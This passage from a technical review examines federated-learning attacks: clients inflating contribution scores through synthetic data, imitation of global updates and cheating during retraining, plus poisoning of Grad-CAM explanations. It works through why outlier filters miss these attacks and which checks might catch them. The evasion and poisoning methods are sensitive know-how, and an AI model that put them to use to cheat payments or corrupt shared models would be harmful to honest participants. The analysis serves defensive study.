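Gao and colleagues trained models with ten clients, each holding about 3,000 images from some of the classes. The malicious client was the one with the lowest FedSV score when all clients were honest. The table shows the malicious client's share of the total score, where an equal share would be 0.1, and the global model's accuracy in per cent. WRN-28-10 and the other two networks are standard image classifiers.

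| Dataset and network | Share, honest | Share, attack | Rank, attack | Accuracy, honest | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 2nd | 76.75 | 77.59 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.076 | 6th | 70.12 | 77.23 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.000 | 0.116 | 4th | 71.57 | 69.66 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.074 | 6th | 73.11 | 72.23 |
| Fashion-MNIST, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.089 | 7th | 64.45 | 60.07 |
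| Fashion-MNIST, VGG16 | 0.000 | 0.107 | 5th | 73.19 | 69.62 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.000 | 0.093 | 6th | 84.11 | 81.20 |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 0.000 | 0.095 | 7th | 75.67 | 77.74 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.000 | 0.126 | 6th | 83.52 | 81.13 |

If the clients divided $1 million according to these shares, the attacker's payment in the first row, the most favourable case for the attacker, would rise from about $55,000 to $168,000. The attack always lifted the client off the bottom of the ranking, but the client reached the top half in only three of the nine settings, and its share exceeded 0.1 in four.

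Some of the rise may not come from the synthetic images. On CIFAR-10 with VGG16, the same client's share also rose from zero to 0.050 when it sent random noise and to 0.045 when it flipped labels, and neither should earn credit. A client chosen for having the lowest score in one run will tend to score higher in another. But in every setting, latent optimisation produced a larger share than any of the simpler attacks.

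Gao and colleagues' normalisation also exaggerates differences between scores. It subtracts the lowest score from every client's score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If four clients have raw scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, their normalised shares are 0, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50. If the first client raises its score to 3.5, the shares become 0.14, 0, 0.29 and 0.57. The second client loses its whole share and the fourth gains, although neither raw score has changed. Gao and colleagues report that the attack reshuffles credit among the honest clients, and the normalisation could cause part of that effect.

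The model's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in only two of the nine settings, and the median change was a loss of 1.9 points, although Gao and colleagues describe accuracy as nearly unchanged in their summary for a general audience. In four settings, a free-rider left the model more accurate than latent optimisation did. Gao and colleagues do not say how large a change in accuracy they would tolerate or how much results varied between repeated runs, so it is hard to tell which changes the attack caused.

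The client may have deserved some of the 7.1-point gain on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10. A decoder trained on similar images contains information that the client's own data lack, so the synthetic examples may have taught the model something useful. A client that augments its pictures may deserve extra credit for the same reason. Gao and colleagues did not include a client that trains on ordinary images from the same decoder without tuning z, which would have separated the value of the extra data from the effect of the manipulation.

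The attack also raised leave-one-out scores. Its effect grew steadily as the client used more synthetic data, from a quarter of the default amount to four times as much. The attack worked in groups of 7, 10, 12 and 15 clients. It helped strong clients much less than weak ones, which have more missing classes to fill.

### Attacks borrowed from centralised training

Researchers had already shown that sellers of training data can inflate its measured value when one company holds all the data. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, 2025) presents two such attacks. In the Shadow Attack, the seller knows roughly what the company's data look like. It trains stand-in models on similar data and uses them to find small changes that make its own examples seem more valuable. In the Outlier Attack, which doesn't require this knowledge, the seller queries the company's model and alters its examples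 until they look unusual, since unusual examples often get high scores. On image classification and text generation, the Shadow Attack raised the seller's payment by at least 200 per cent, and the Outlier Attack raised it by 185 to 643 per cent.

Gao and colleagues adapted both attacks to federated learning and compared them with latent optimisation. The table also includes their plain alignment attack, which only matches an honest update's direction and length. Each row shows a different malicious client's share of the score and its rank.

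| Rank without attack | Plain alignment | Shadow | Outlier | Latent optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.124 (2nd) | 0.125 (3rd) | 0.092 (5th) | 0.163 (1st) |
| 6th | 0.087 (5th) | 0.082 (5th) | 0.066 (7th) | 0.101 (4th) |
| 10th | 0.105 (7th) | 0.113 (6th) | 0.080 (8th) | 0.163 (4th) |

The Outlier Attack pushed the two stronger clients down the ranking. It also left the global model at 67 to 69 per cent accuracy, compared with 74 to 75 under latent optimisation. The Shadow Attack did about as well as plain alignment. A server that scores whole updates has no access to the individual examples, and training and averaging dilute whatever made them look valuable.

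Gao and colleagues ran latent optimisation separately for the Shadow and Outlier comparison, and its results there differ from those in the earlier table by up to 0.011 in the share and three points in accuracy. If this is ordinary variation between runs, accuracy differences of two or three points in that table mean little.

### Calculating the update that scores best

Latent optimisation steers towards updates that are likely to score well. A client that knows the server's scoring rule and validation set, and can see the other clients' updates, can maximise its score directly. Pejo and colleagues call this attack Self Improvement. Under leave-one-out, the attacker cannot change the loss of the model built without its update, so it maximises its score by minimising the global model's validation loss, in effect training on the server's validation set.

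Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 0, and its validation loss is (w − 1)². Five clients have equal weight, and the four honest ones each send an update of 0.9. If the fifth also sends 0.9, the model moves to 0.9 with or without that client, so its leave-one-out score is 0. If it sends 1.4 instead, the average is exactly 1, the loss falls from 0.01 to 0, and the score is 0.01. The attacker has to know the validation loss and the other four updates to find 1.4.

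The best update depends on the scoring rule. Sending 1.4 would lower the client's Shapley value from 0.198 to 0.170, because the model would overshoot in small groups. The best choice under the Shapley rule is about 1.06, which raises the value to 0.205, a gain of about 4 per cent, whereas the leave-one-out score rose from zero. Pejo and colleagues also found in their experiments that relative gains were usually larger under leave-one-out than under GTG, the approximate Shapley method.

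Pejo and colleagues tested Self Improvement on ADULT, a set of census records, with five clients and ten repetitions. When the attacker cheated in the third round only, its leave-one-out score for that round more than tripled on average, with both IID and non-IID data. Its GTG score roughly doubled with IID data and rose by 58 per cent with non-IID data. The attack needed the entire validation set to work, and memory limits kept them from trying it on their larger image task.

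These are strong assumptions, though Pejo and colleagues argue that clients often know which benchmark the server uses. The attacker might see the other updates by running the server itself, in a setup where the other clients can check only the scoring, or by intercepting traffic with a network provider's help. They leave open whether a similar dataset and estimates of the honest updates would be enough.

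Pejo and colleagues also question whether Self Improvement is an attack, since the client supplies a better update by the agreed measure and so deserves its higher score. This argument holds only if the validation set still represents the data the model will be used on. A client that fits its update to the validation records may lower the measured loss without improving the model on new ones, and the server would have no held-out data left to detect this.

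### Lowering a rival's score

In Targeted Decrease, the second attack by Pejo and colleagues, a client chooses its update to minimise a particular rival's score. It solves

minimise φ(rival) + γ‖wₐ‖²  subject to  [L(w) − L(ŵ)]² < ε

Here φ(rival) is the rival's score for the round, L is the validation loss and wₐ is the model the attacker sends. The global model is w with the attacker's contribution and ŵ without it. The constant γ, set to 0.001, discourages extreme values. The limit ε, set to 0.005, lets the attacker change the validation loss by at most about 0.07 in a round.

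In the one-parameter example, suppose the rival has unusual data and sends 1.4, while the attacker and the other three clients send 0.9. The model reaches 1, and the rival's leave-one-out score is 0.01. If the attacker sends 1.9 instead, the model overshoots to 1.2, with a loss of 0.04. Without the rival it would have reached 1.15, with a loss of 0.0225, so the rival's score is now −0.0175 and the rival appears to be harming the model. But without the attacker, the model would have reached 1.025 with almost no loss, so the attacker's score falls from about 0 to −0.039, a bigger drop than the rival's.

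In the experiments, too, the attacker always lost more score than its victim, and under GTG the honest clients it had not targeted often gained. A client paid by score would lose money by doing this. The attack makes more sense for a competitor that wants the rival expelled, or for someone who controls two clients and sacrifices one to benefit the other.

Targeted Decrease also depends on the rival's update differing from those of the other clients. If the other four clients had all sent 1, any deviation by the attacker would have raised their scores, because each of them would have diluted the damage. The table shows the average size of the change in score, multiplied by 100, when the attack took place only in the third round.

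| Scoring rule and data | Self Improvement, attacker's gain, ADULT | Targeted Decrease, change in rival's score, ADULT | Targeted Decrease, change in rival's score, Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, IID | 0.08 | 0.14 | 6.28 |
| GTG, IID | 0.23 | 0.11 | 29.71 |
| Leave-one-out, non-IID | 0.16 | 2.75 | 8.30 |
| GTG, non-IID | 2.37 | 4.04 | 20.06 |

On ADULT, all the changes to the rival's score were statistically significant with non-IID data, but none were with IID data. The attack was more effective on the image task, although with IID data the GTG result varied so much between repetitions that it narrowly missed significance.

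Targeted Decrease needs less information than Self Improvement, since 1 to 3 per cent of the validation set was enough. It is also less subtle, because the limit on the loss applies to each round separately, and the loss diverged when Pejo and colleagues repeated the attack over many rounds.

### Cheating while the server computes the scores

Clients can also misreport their data more simply. Sim, Fan and colleagues point out that participants in collaborative training can submit duplicated or noisy data to raise their own valuations or to stop others from benefiting. Such data can affect the finished model. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a client that trains honestly and cheats only after the model is finished.

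Their attack targets servers that compute scores by retraining. Each client divides its data into blocks, and once the final model is complete, the server asks the clients to retrain on various subsets of the blocks. It measures the accuracy v(S) for each subset S and combines the results into a score. The server cannot see the data, so it cannot check whether a client used the requested blocks.

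Under any linear scoring rule, which includes leave-one-out and the Shapley value, client i's score is a weighted sum of these accuracies:

φᵢ = Σ βᵢ(S) v(S)

The client gains from a higher accuracy wherever βᵢ(S) is positive and from a lower one wherever it is negative. For the Shapley value, the weight of any subset other than the empty and the full one is

βᵢ(S) = (mᵢ(S) M − mᵢ|S|) × (|S| − 1)! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

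Here M is the total number of blocks, mᵢ is the number client i holds, and mᵢ(S) is the number of its blocks in S. The weight is positive when the client's share of the blocks in S is larger than its share of all the blocks.

Suppose client A holds blocks a₁ and a₂, and client B holds block b. When the server requests only one of A's blocks and B does not take part, the weight is positive, so A secretly trains on both. When the server requests one of A's blocks together with b, the weight is negative, so A corrupts its data.

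| Blocks requested | Weight in A's score | Accuracy if A is honest | Accuracy if A cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ alone, or a₂ alone | +1/6 each | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| a₁ and a₂ | +1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| b alone | −1/3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| a₁ and b, or a₂ and b | −1/6 each | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| All three | +2/3 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

A's score rises from 0.45 to 0.58, and B's falls from 0.35 to 0.22. With $1 million to divide, A would receive about $729,000 instead of $563,000. The final model's accuracy is 0.80 in both cases because the server trained it before the valuation began.

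Some scoring rules do not divide a fixed total among participants, so an attacker that raises its own score may raise the others' scores too. The attacker therefore changes an accuracy only when doing so raises its own score without raising the others' combined score. This is guaranteed to work as long as each change moves the accuracy in the intended direction.

Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three clients, one of them malicious, on seven tasks covering tables, images and text. They ran each test 15 times with each of three training methods. The table gives the average change in scores, in per cent. Beta Shapley and the Banzhaf value are variants of the Shapley value that weight groups of different sizes differently.

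| Scoring rule | Attacker's score | Other clients' combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | +77 | −90 |
| Leave-one-out | +97 | 0 |
| Beta Shapley | +85 | −35 |
| Banzhaf value | +51 | −71 |

These are symmetric percentage changes, usually defined as the change divided by the average of the old and new values. By that definition, a change of +77 per cent makes a score about 2.25 times as high, and a change of −90 per cent lowers it by about 62 per cent.

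The attacker cheats only when the server leaves out one of the attacker's own blocks. The other clients' leave-one-out scores do not change, because the server measures them by leaving out those clients' blocks, and the attacker has no reason to interfere with those runs. In the example above, A's two blocks would each have a leave-one-out score of 0.05 if A were honest. If A corrupted its remaining block each time the server left out the other, the accuracy would fall to 0.45 and each score would rise to 0.35.

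The attack can still harm later models if the server uses the scores to decide which data to keep. Zheng and colleagues had the server retrain on the blocks with above-average Shapley values. Because the attacker's blocks had inflated values, the new model's performance was 8.3 per cent lower on average than with honest scores. On Yahoo, one of the text tasks, it was 33 to 39 per cent lower.

The server could try to hide which subset it is testing, so the client would not know whether to help or sabotage. Zheng and colleagues found that a client can still estimate the average sign of its weight and cheat successfully. They also designed a scoring rule, Truth-Shapley, that removes the incentive to cheat.

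Rules such as FedSV and GTG rebuild each subset's models from updates that the clients have already sent, so clients have no retraining stage in which to cheat. These rules are still vulnerable to attacks on the updates themselves, including latent optimisation and ACE, the prediction attack by Xu and colleagues. Retraining for every subset is practical only with few clients, so the overvaluation attack matters most to small consortia that retrain to get an exact valuation because large sums depend on it.

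## Whether the defences detect attacks on contribution scores

In the tests published so far, filters that inspect updates have caught score-inflating clients less often than random guessing would. Most filters accept an update that lies close to the other clients' updates, and many scoring rules give the most credit to an update that lies close to the average of those updates. A client can therefore pass the filter and earn a high score with the same update.

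In the five-client example, the four honest clients send (1.3, ±0.3) and (0.7, ±0.3). The fifth, an imitator, does no training and sends a copy of the last global change, (1, 0). Its squared distance from each honest client is 0.18. Krum scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, so the imitator scores 0.36. Each honest client's nearest neighbours are the imitator, at 0.18, and another honest client, at 0.36, so it scores 0.54. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, which is the imitator's. The table shows the imitator's results on this and other checks.

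| Check | Imitator | Honest clients | What the server prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum score | 0.36 | 0.54 | Low |
| Distance from the median update | 0 | 0.42 | Low |
| Cosine with an FLTrust reference of (1, 0) | 1 | 0.97 or 0.92 | High |
| Highest cosine with another client (FoolsGold) | 0.97 | 0.98 | Low |
| Length, where the median is 1 | 1 | 1.33 or 0.76 | No more than the median |

The imitator also has the highest cosine similarity with the average update. If the five clients split $1 million in proportion to their cosines, the imitator would receive about $209,000 and the honest clients about $204,000 or $192,000 each.

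A robustness guarantee does not help, because it covers only the aggregate. In this example, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all return (1, 0), exactly the honest mean, yet the client that did no work receives the largest payment.

Inspecting the update more closely would not reveal the attack either, because an honest client with a large, balanced dataset might also send (1, 0) and deserve the credit. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2020) similarly argued that defences that look for abnormal updates cannot catch a copied update, because it is designed to match the global model.

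The overlap is weaker for scores that reward what the other clients lack. In the one-parameter example of Self Improvement, where a client calculates the update that scores best, four honest clients send 0.9 and the attacker sends 1.4. A leave-one-out rule gives no credit here to a client that imitates the others, so an attacker has to move away from them to earn any. Krum ranks the attacker last, with a score of 0.50 against 0 for the honest clients. Zeno, which tests each update on held-out data, also ranks the attacker last, because 1.4 alone leaves a loss of 0.16 and 0.9 leaves 0.01. Either rule would discard the attacker's update. Real honest updates differ from one another, however, which gives an attacker more room to deviate without being discarded.

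### The detection tests

Xu and colleagues tested five filters against ACE, which predicts the next global update, on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client among ten. They gave the server an advantage by assuming that it knew how many clients were malicious. They also had to adapt some of the filters, because an aggregation rule such as the trimmed mean does not normally accuse anyone:

- Multi-Krum accuses the client whose update has the largest total distance to the others.
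- The trimmed mean accuses the client whose values are most often among the extremes.
- FABA accuses the client furthest from the mean update.
- Sniper links updates that lie within a set distance of each other, treats the largest fully linked group as honest and accuses the rest.
- FoolsGold accuses the client whose past updates are most similar to another client's.

Xu and colleagues report precision, the share of accusations that were correct, and recall, the share of malicious updates that the server caught. Both were between 0 and 0.033 for every filter, compared with 0.10 for random guessing. With one attacker and 60 rounds of training, a recall of 0.017 means that the filter caught the attacker in one round. The table converts each recall figure into the number of rounds in which the filter caught the attacker.

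| Filter | CFFL, equal samples | CFFL, uneven amounts | CFFL, missing classes | RFFL, equal samples | RFFL, uneven amounts | RFFL, missing classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FABA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sniper | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FoolsGold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random guessing | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

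Bad luck is unlikely to explain this result, because random guessing would catch the attacker at most once in only about 1.4 per cent of 60-round runs. The filters did worse than chance because the attacker's update was nearly always closer to the centre than at least one honest update. Multi-Krum flagged an honest client in 59 of 60 rounds, so a server that punished flagged clients would almost always have punished the wrong one. The single correct detection may have come in the first round, before the attacker had a past update to copy.

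Given this result, a server could instead flag the client closest to the centre as the attacker. That would work in the five-client example, but FedAvg gives the most weight to the client with the most data, which moves the average towards that client's update. The rule would therefore often flag the largest honest contributor.

Even when ACE lengthened its malicious update by multiplying its prediction by up to 2.5, under RFFL with equal samples, no filter caught it in more than one round. Krum would easily reject (2.5, 0) in the five-client example, so the honest updates in the experiment must have been scattered far more widely around their mean. Such scatter lets an attacker send an update far from the mean without being caught.

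Gao and colleagues tested one filter against latent optimisation, the attack that mixes synthetic examples of missing classes into a client's real data. The server removed updates that lay far from the rest. The researchers counted the attacker as caught in each round where the server removed its update. The table gives the results, averaged over the rounds.

| Dataset and network | Precision | Recall |
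|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, WRN-28-10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Random guessing | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With one attacker, precision in a single round cannot exceed recall. The Fashion-MNIST figures therefore make sense only if the server removed nobody in some rounds and the precision average left those rounds out. Precision is then the fairer measure for comparison with random guessing, which accuses someone in every round.

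Gao and colleagues conclude that their attack evades standard geometry-based defences, but they tested only one. The test also suits the attack unusually well, because the client corrects its update whenever it lies too far from the honest ones, and that defence measures nearly the same quantity. An ordinary client might get caught more often because it cannot see the honest updates.

### What the tests leave out

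Both sets of detection tests used one attacker among ten clients, so FoolsGold had no pair of similar attackers to find. It would catch several ACE clients with the same settings, because they would all send the same prediction. Xu and colleagues measured score gains when up to 30 per cent of clients were malicious, but they tested the filters against only one attacker.

Colluding clients could hide the similarity of their copies by adding random noise, but this would lower their scores. Suppose each adds independent noise with the same norm as the prediction. In a large model, this noise is nearly orthogonal to everything else, so the cosine between two copies falls from 1 to about 0.5. Each copy's cosine with the true global update falls to about 0.71, even if the prediction was perfect. Honest updates behave the same way if they consist of a shared direction plus independent variation.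 Colluders who added enough noise to hide completely would therefore earn about as much as an average honest client, which is still a gain for a client with poor data or none.

The tests also count accusations, but clients care about how much each of them is paid. No experiment measured the scores when ACE or latent optimisation was run with a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. Xu and colleagues describe ACE as independent of the aggregation rule, but all five scoring methods in their tests used some kind of weighted average. Pejo and colleagues tested their two attacks only under FedAvg. They argue that robust rules would miss Self Improvement because weaker attacks already evade them. The one-parameter example shows that this does not necessarily follow, since Self Improvement does not limit how far its update can be from the others.

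Xu and colleagues did not test several important defences. They left out those that test updates on held-out data because, they argue, ACE already deceives scoring rules that use such data. This is a fair argument against simple loss checks, which measure much the same thing as a leave-one-out score. They also did not run FLTrust, but argue that it would trust ACE because it compares each update with the global update. FLTrust actually compares each update with one that the server computes on its own trusted data, but the argument still holds if those data resemble the clients', because the two updates will then point in similar directions. In *FRIDA*, Recasens, Horváth and colleagues (2024) also expect methods like FLTrust to miss ACE, but they did not test this. No published experiment appears to have run FLTrust, FLAME or FLDetector against an attack designed to raise contribution scores.

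Filters may do even worse near the end of training, when the mean of the honest updates has shrunk and random differences dominate. In *Secure-CHG*, Che, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Multi-Krum against label flipping with 20 per cent malicious clients. The defence broke down after about 20 rounds, and the attack's success rate averaged 42 per cent over the next 30 rounds. The paper lists manipulating scores and payments among an attacker's late-stage aims, but its main results concern backdoors and label flipping.

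### Signals that could work

An update's length and direction are unlikely to reveal ACE, because ACE controls both. An average is usually shorter than the updates it combines, since their random parts cancel, but the multiplier that ACE uses to raise cosine scores would also hide this difference from a server that looked for unusually short updates.

A client's history looks more promising, but FLDetector and ACE share a prediction formula. Suppose both estimate H, the effect of a change in the model on the next update, in the same way. The server expects

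Δₖ(t−1) + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

and the ACE client sends

Uₜ₋₁ + H(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where Uₜ₋₁ is the last global update. The difference is Uₜ₋₁ − Δₖ(t−1), which is the error in the client's own prediction one round earlier. If the client predicted (0.144, 0.10) and the global update turned out to be (0.15, 0.10), FLDetector would record an error of only 0.006 in the next round. An honest client's update varies with the random batches it trains on, so it could easily look less consistent than the imitator. FLDetector might therefore remove honest clients.

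Inspecting the models' parameters is also unlikely to reveal these attacks. DeepSight treats a change concentrated in one class's output parameters as suspicious. An imitator's update covers all the classes the other clients hold. A latent-optimisation client adds examples of classes it lacks, which spreads its changes more evenly than honest training on its own data would. Both could look less suspicious than an honest client with only two or three classes.

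Some defences use contribution scores themselves to find attackers. *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025), which shares its name with the federated Shapley scoring rule, identifies malicious clients by their estimated Shapley values. Score inflation would defeat this defence directly, because it raises the value that the server uses to judge the attacker. The defence by Che and colleagues combines a Shapley-style score with each client's training loss, assuming that a poisoned task conflicts with the main one and keeps the loss high. A client that only wants more credit has no conflicting task to keep its loss high, and the server relies on the client to report that loss.

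Monitoring the loss is most useful for detecting Targeted Decrease, the attack that lowers a rival's score. If the attacker raised the loss by its full allowance of about 0.07 per round and honest clients reversed none of the increase, the loss would rise by 0.7 over ten rounds. A ten-class model that guesses at random has a loss of 2.3. Pejo and colleagues conclude from their repeated attacks that simple performance monitoring would be enough to detect them.

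An attacker could avoid this by attacking only once, but a single attack may achieve little. On Fashion-MNIST with non-IID data, attacking in the third round alone changed the victim's GTG score by about 3 per cent, compared with 36 per cent when the attacker repeated the attack across rounds. The attacker's score also always fell more than its victim's, so a server that saw the loss rise would probably identify the attacker by looking for the client whose score had fallen most.

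### Checking whether a client trained

Recasens and colleagues look for direct evidence of training. In one version of their method, the server sends every client 100 extra examples, called canaries, to train on along with its own data. The server then checks whether the client's model has learned the canaries, using either the model's loss on them or the alignment between the client's update and the canaries' gradients.

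The alignment check works because the gradients of different examples are nearly orthogonal in large models. If an update is the average of the gradients of n examples, including a canary, its inner product with the canary's gradient is about that gradient's squared length divided by n. If the client never trained on the canary, the product is about zero. In another version, the server infers the mix of labels in each client's data from the changes to the model's last layer, and needs no canaries.

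Fresh canaries should expose an ACE client that does no training, because a prediction from past global models contains no trace of examples the server has just sent. If the server reused canaries, past global updates would already contain their trace, and the client's prediction would reproduce it. A more careful attacker could train on the 100 canaries alone and add the result to its prediction, which would still take far less computation than training on thousands of examples. Recasens and colleagues did not test ACE, only three strategies that add noise to the global model or its last change.

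Nakamura's detector checks for copying by having the server simulate what a copied update would produce. Nakamura also tested it against a stronger imitation, in which the free-rider divides the last global change into as many small steps as an honest client would take in training and adds noise to each. The resulting record of weight changes looks more natural than one invented in a single step.

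A server could extend the simulation to ACE, since it holds every past global model that the attacker uses. ACE has few settings, mainly how many past changes it stores and how many rounds ahead it predicts, and its multiplier doesn't affect a cosine comparison. The server could calculate ACE's prediction for each likely combination of settings and compare every client's update with the results. An unaltered ACE update would match one of these predictions almost exactly, while an honest update would differ from all of them because of its own random variation. An attacker could add noise to blur the match, but this would also lower its score. No one appears to have tested this.

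These checks cannot catch a client that really trains. A latent-optimisation client would learn the canaries along with its real and synthetic examples, and its record of weight changes would be genuine. The canary and simulation checks also require the server to see information from each client separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers, one to handle the clients' identities and the other to handle their updates.

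In peer-to-peer training, which has no server, clients can misreport the contribution scores themselves. *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) simulates malicious clients that add 0.5 to their own scores in every round, and groups that raise one another's scores. It measures the attack's success by dividing the malicious clients' total score with cheating by their total without it. Adding a mitigation step to the method lowered this ratio. The step limits what malicious clients can gain but does not necessarily identify them.

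### Whether a useful update deserves its score

Pejo and colleagues argue that a client using Self Improvement deserves its higher score, but also call the method an attack on the fairness of the reward system. These claims are hard to reconcile unless the consortium first decides what it wants to reward.

If clients are paid for whatever lowers the validation loss, the client has earned its money. If they are paid for data and training, a useful test is whether the server could have produced the same update from what it already had. Self Improvement fails this test because the server holds the validation set and the other clients' updates that the attack needs, and could run the same optimisation itself. The client has therefore contributed nothing that only it could supply.

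Imitation has an even weaker claim to credit, because ACE makes its predictions from past global models alone. These predictions sometimes made the model more accurate, but the server could have calculated them and added them to the average without paying anyone. ACE earns credit for other clients' earlier training while reducing those clients' share.

Synthetic data are a harder case, because how much credit a client deserves depends on the decoder that generates the images. Gao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could obtain a decoder from a public model. The server could then generate the same images itself, so the client would deserve little credit for them. A client that built its decoder from private data no one else held would have contributed something new, as a hospital with unusual patients would.

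The client's extra credit is easier to justify on CIFAR-10 with WRN-28-10, where latent optimisation made the model more accurate, than on Fashion-MNIST with the same network, where the client's share rose while accuracy fell.

Ordinary data augmentation is not manipulation, because the client uses pictures that the server does not have and does the training itself. A server that treated every deliberate attempt to raise a score as manipulation would also punish clients who augment their data, and would discourage the extra effort that contribution payments are meant to encourage.

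## Attacks on the model's explanations

A contribution score attributes a model's quality to clients, while feature attribution explains a single prediction by showing which parts of the input influenced it. For images, the result is usually a saliency map. Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, trained a model to detect deepfakes, videos in which software has altered a person's face. When the model flags a frame as fake, a reviewer can use the saliency map to see whether the model relied on a mismatched edge around the face or on something irrelevant in the background.

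Most of the work below uses a method called Grad-CAM. An image network's last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, which are grids showing where in the picture the network found a certain pattern. Grad-CAM adds these grids together and sets negative totals to zero:

M = max(0, Σₖ aₖ Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is feature map k, and aₖ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to Aₖ, so patterns that raise the score more get more weight.

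### How a map can move while the prediction stays the same

Suppose a fire detector divides each photo into four regions and has two feature maps, one for flames and one for an orange glow in the sky. In one photo, the flame map is 4 in the bottom-left region and 0 elsewhere, and the glow map is 2 in both top regions and 0 elsewhere, so each map averages 1. The model's score for "fire" is a weighted sum of the two averages, which makes Grad-CAM's weights proportional to the model's own weights.

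| Model | Weight on flames | Weight on glow | Score for "fire" | Map, bottom left | Map, each top region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 0.4 |
| Poisoned | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 3.6 |

The clean and poisoned models give the same answer, but the poisoned model's explanation map highlights the sky. The model's accuracy stays the same as long as flames and glow appear together, so an ordinary test set would not reveal the change. However, the model could miss a fire at noon, when the glow is hard to see.

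Researchers first attacked explanations in centrally trained models. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), Viering and colleagues altered a network's weights to manipulate its Grad-CAM maps, and proposed a backdoor that restores the original maps when the input contains a trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) describes triggers that change the explanation, the prediction or both. In one test, a trigger made an Android malware classifier label malware as harmless and highlight harmless features in its explanation. Another version changed the prediction but kept the original explanation, which defeated defences that use explanations to detect backdoors.

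In 2018, Bhagoji and colleagues used several methods to explain a decision by a clean model in federated learning and by one with their single-picture backdoor. The explanations looked almost identical, although the attacker had not tried to control them. They compared the explanations only by eye and for a sample picture, so the result does not show how often a backdoor leaves explanations unchanged.

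### Recolouring the training pictures

The Chromatic Perturbation Module, the attack by Riya and colleagues, is a form of data poisoning. The malicious client keeps the correct labels and trains as instructed, but first recolours its pictures. For each one, it tries combinations of three changes:

- rotating all the hues
- multiplying the red, green or blue values by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5
- adjusting brightness and contrast

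The attack discards any version of the picture that changes the current global model's prediction. Of the rest, it keeps the one whose Grad-CAM map is least similar to the original picture's map, as measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

Recolouring works because Grad-CAM tends to highlight areas that stand out in colour. Suppose the highlighted object has average red, green and blue values of (200, 120, 60) and the background has (80, 100, 140). Halving the red and blue values everywhere changes the differences between them from 120, 20 and 80 to 60, 20 and 40, so the object stands out much less.

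On CIFAR-10, rotating the hues succeeded for 60 per cent of pictures, adjusting brightness and contrast for 52 per cent and rescaling the colour channels for 83 per cent. The combined search succeeded for every picture, with an average similarity of 0.48. Random recolouring that shifted the maps to a similar degree caused many wrong predictions.

These figures describe recoloured pictures shown to a clean model. The poisoning happens when a client trains on such pictures and the model learns to recognise objects with weaker colour cues. It probably comes to rely on other features, which shifts its maps for unaltered pictures too.

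The effect builds up over rounds because every client, including the honest ones, starts each round from a global model that already contains part of the shift. The malicious clients also recalculate their recolouring against each new model. Honest training does little to restore the old maps because it rewards correct predictions, and the predictions are still correct.

Riya and colleagues tested the attack with MobileNet and DenseNet121, two standard image networks pre-trained on a large photo collection. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes), Animals-10 (28,000 pictures of ten kinds of animal) and Fire (about 3,000 outdoor photos). The table shows results after 50 rounds. Peak overlap is the percentage of the most highlighted pixels that the clean and poisoned models' maps share.

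| Dataset | SSIM, 10% malicious | SSIM, 30% | SSIM, 50% | Peak overlap, 10% | Peak overlap, 50% | Matching predictions, no attack | Matching predictions, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.63 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 66.3 | 35.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| Animals-10 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 69.8 | 39.6 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| Fire | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 70.9 | 41.3 | 98.4 | 95.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 61.2 | 40.7 | 95.6 | 95.1 |

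The headline figures in the paper's abstract need correcting. Peak overlap fell to as low as 35 per cent, not by up to 35 per cent. The reported accuracy of over 96 per cent can't be ordinary accuracy, because the model reached only 70.2 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 61.8 per cent on CIFAR-100 even without an attack.

The high figures are rates of matching predictions, and the paper defines a match in two ways. If the figures compare the poisoned model with a clean one, 95 per cent agreement means the two models' accuracy differs by at most five points. If they compare one model's predictions on original and recoloured pictures, they don't measure whether the attack lowered accuracy.

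Riya and colleagues suggest that explanations become untrustworthy when SSIM falls below 0.4 and peak overlap below about 50 per cent. No dataset reached that point with 10 per cent malicious clients, and with 30 per cent SSIM was only around 0.4. They also describe the drift as roughly proportional to the share of malicious clients and the number of rounds, but on CIFAR-10 five times as many attackers less than doubled the loss of similarity, from 0.37 to 0.68.

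### Maps also move without an attacker

In these tests, SSIM without an attack is exactly 1, apparently because the clean model is compared with itself. Two honestly trained models would also produce different maps, so the tests don't show how much of the drift the attack caused.

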